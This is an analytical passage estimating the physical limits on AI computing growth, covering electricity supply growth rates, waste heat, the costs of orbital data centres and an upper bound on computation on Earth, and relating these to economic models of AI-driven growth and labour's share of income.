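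The IEA starts from much smaller economic gains than GATE. It worked with the OECD to estimate how much AI could raise productivity in individual tasks, whereas in GATE, AI can replace workers and then grow in number. The IEA also expects most of the gains in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries, where an extra dollar of output needs relatively little energy.

The size of the economic gain matters more than its energy intensity. Suppose each 1% rise in output increases energy demand by 0.5%. If AI made the world economy 8% larger by 2035, energy demand would rise by about 4%. If output instead grew by 20% a year for five years, it would be 2.5 times as large, and energy demand would rise by almost 60%.

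Low energy intensity would also be a doubtful assumption in the economy GATE models. A law firm uses little energy now because people do most of the work, but a data centre doing the same work might use a lot. The IEA's estimate is reasonable for an economy where AI mainly assists people over the next decade, but it is of little use for one that runs on digital workers.

### How fast could electricity supply grow?

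World electricity use has doubled about every 19 years over the long run, according to aleph.se's *Energy requirements of the singularity*, which is growth of 3.7% a year. Individual countries have grown faster. China, for example, roughly tripled its generation between 2000 and 2010, or about 12% a year. World solar generation has recently doubled about every three years, or 26% a year, but from a small base.

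The table applies these rates to total world supply. AI's power demand starts at 30 GW and grows 1.8-fold a year, as in the earlier projection in which computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Growth of world electricity supply | Years until AI would need all of it |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 |
| 3.7% a year, the long-run trend | 8.6 |
| 12% a year, China's rate in 2000–2010 | 10.1 |
| 26% a year, solar's recent rate | 13.5 |

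If the world expanded its energy supply as fast as China did, the date would move by only two years. New energy sources can support much more computing, but they cannot sustain the current growth rate of AI's power demand for long.

Land does not seriously limit solar power at the present scale. A solar farm in a sunny region yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night and including the gaps between panels. At that yield, farms covering about 330,000 square kilometres, or 0.2% of the world's land, could supply all the electricity the world uses now. Farms on 10% of the land, about as much as all the world's cropland, could supply 150,000 GW, or 45 times present use. They would need storage and long power lines, and would compete with farming, forests and wildlife for space.

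### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth has to radiate this heat into space along with the heat from sunlight, and it can do so only by becoming warmer.

| Quantity | Watts | Share of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025, with overhead | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00002% |
| World electricity use | 3.3 × 10¹² | 0.003% |
| All human energy use | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 0.02% |
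| Solar farms on 10% of land | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1% |
| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 100% |

Human energy use is about 1/5,800 of absorbed sunlight, so it directly heats the planet far less than greenhouse gases do. That heating would increase if energy use kept growing. Releasing heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would add 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. By standard estimates of climate sensitivity, that would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

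The aleph.se post estimates from past trends that people would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 300 years. This matches the trend for electricity, but total energy use has doubled only about every 45 years, and at that rate it would take almost 600 years. By contrast, if AI's power demand grew 1.8-fold a year, its heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 18 years.

The heat released per unit of electricity depends on the source. A nuclear power station with an efficiency of one-third releases three joules of heat for each joule of electricity, including the heat released when the electricity is used. A fusion plant that drove a steam turbine would have the same problem, even with unlimited fuel. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If bright desert reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs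 an extra 25% of the sunlight and turns perhaps 20% of the sunlight into electricity. It therefore adds about 1.25 joules of heat per joule of electricity, and would add much less on darker land.

### Could data centres move into orbit?

A satellite in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds or atmosphere in the way. It receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, while a sunny site on the ground averages 200 to 250. In November 2025, Google announced its Suncatcher research project and estimated that a panel in orbit could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth. In January 2026, SpaceX applied to US regulators to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

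Satellites would also avoid the queue for grid connections and release most of their heat directly into space. The main difficulty is the cost of launching them. If a satellite weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt, including its computers, solar panels and radiators, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 20,000 tonnes.

At $1,500 to $3,000 per kilogram, a rough range for today's large rockets, the launches would cost $30 billion to $60 billion. A complete one-gigawatt campus on the ground costs about $41 billion. Google thinks launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would reduce the launch cost to $4 billion. Moving to orbit would save about $4.5 billion of electricity over five years and about $2 billion of power infrastructure. Those savings would cover launch prices of up to about $325 per kilogram, but only if the satellites cost no more than the building and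 cooling systems they replaced.

Satellites have no air or water to carry heat away, so they have to radiate it:

heat radiated per square metre = emissivity × σ × T⁴

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the temperature in kelvin. A radiator panel at 60 °C with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 630 watts per square metre from each side. A gigawatt of computing would need about 0.8 square kilometres of these two-sided radiators, or 1.3 square kilometres at 20 °C, and more in either case because they would also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. The solar panels, at 25% efficiency, would cover about 3 square kilometres. Radiating the heat is therefore possible, but the radiators add weight, and pumps have to move heat from every chip to the radiators.

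Radiation in space can also corrupt memory and damage chips, and technicians cannot easily replace failed parts. Training large models requires very fast links between chips, so separate satellites would have to fly close together and communicate by laser.

The early flights were tiny by comparison. In May 2025, a Chinese company launched the first 12 satellites of a network for processing data in orbit. In November 2025, the US start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 and later ran small language models on it. The chip draws at most 700 W, less than a millionth of a gigawatt. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

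Computing in orbit could eventually avoid the limit that waste heat sets on Earth, but not soon. Supplying 3,300 GW, the world's average electricity use, would take 66 million tonnes of satellites at the same weight per kilowatt. At ten 100-tonne launches a day, putting them in orbit would take about 180 years, and their chips would need replacing long before that.

### A rough upper bound for Earth

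GATE caps computation on Earth at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. The cap is 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, from Ho and colleagues' estimate of the CMOS limit, multiplied by 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth in a year.

This maximum is very generous. It corresponds to 1.6 million GW of power, and solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre would need more than all the world's land to supply it. The efficiency figure is also for 4-bit operations, while the model's figure for present chips, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, is the H100's speed at 16 bits. Using the 16-bit limit instead would lower the maximum about 14-fold.

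The table gives a more cautious estimate in 16-bit operations. Its efficiency range is the one Ho and colleagues found, a factor of five in either direction.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 1.5 × 10¹³ W (solar farms on 1% of land) | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ W (10% of land) | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W (1% of absorbed sunlight) |
| Chip efficiency at the CMOS limit, FLOP per joule | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
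| Share of power that reaches the chips | 41% | 60% | 100% |
| Computation per year | 1 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10³⁷ FLOP |
| Compared with AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 18,000 times | 1.3 million times | 90 million times |

The low and high columns differ about 5,000-fold, though the three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Power is the largest source of uncertainty, and it depends as much on choices about land and warming as on technology.

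If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, it would reach the low bound in 11 years, the middle one in 15 and the high one in 20. If it instead grew by 37% a year, the rate if spending stayed a constant share of gross world product (GWP), it would reach the middle bound in about 45 years.

Money would probably run short first. At today's $41 billion per gigawatt, data centres using 150,000 GW would cost about 52 times the world's yearly output. To build them, the world would need a much larger economy or much cheaper data centres, and probably both.

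Nordhaus is more optimistic about physical limits. He argues that improvements in energy efficiency could overcome shortages of energy and materials, since the energy needed for a given amount of computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, an early electronic computer. But the CMOS limit probably allows chips to become only about 200 times more energy-efficient than Nvidia's H100.

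The bound also matters for Restrepo's assumption that computing can grow without limit. He cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s. Even at the 4-bit CMOS limit, that capacity would require the power of more than 500 billion Suns, so the estimate cannot describe computing on Earth.

Restrepo predicts that labour's share of income will fall towards zero because computing capacity will far exceed that of human brains. He estimates each brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so eight billion brains would provide between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s. The middle bound for computers is 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s. By Restrepo's formula, labour's share could then be at most 0.3% with the lower brain estimate and at most 24% with the higher one. Human work might therefore keep a noticeable share of the economy if computing stayed on Earth and used conventional chips.
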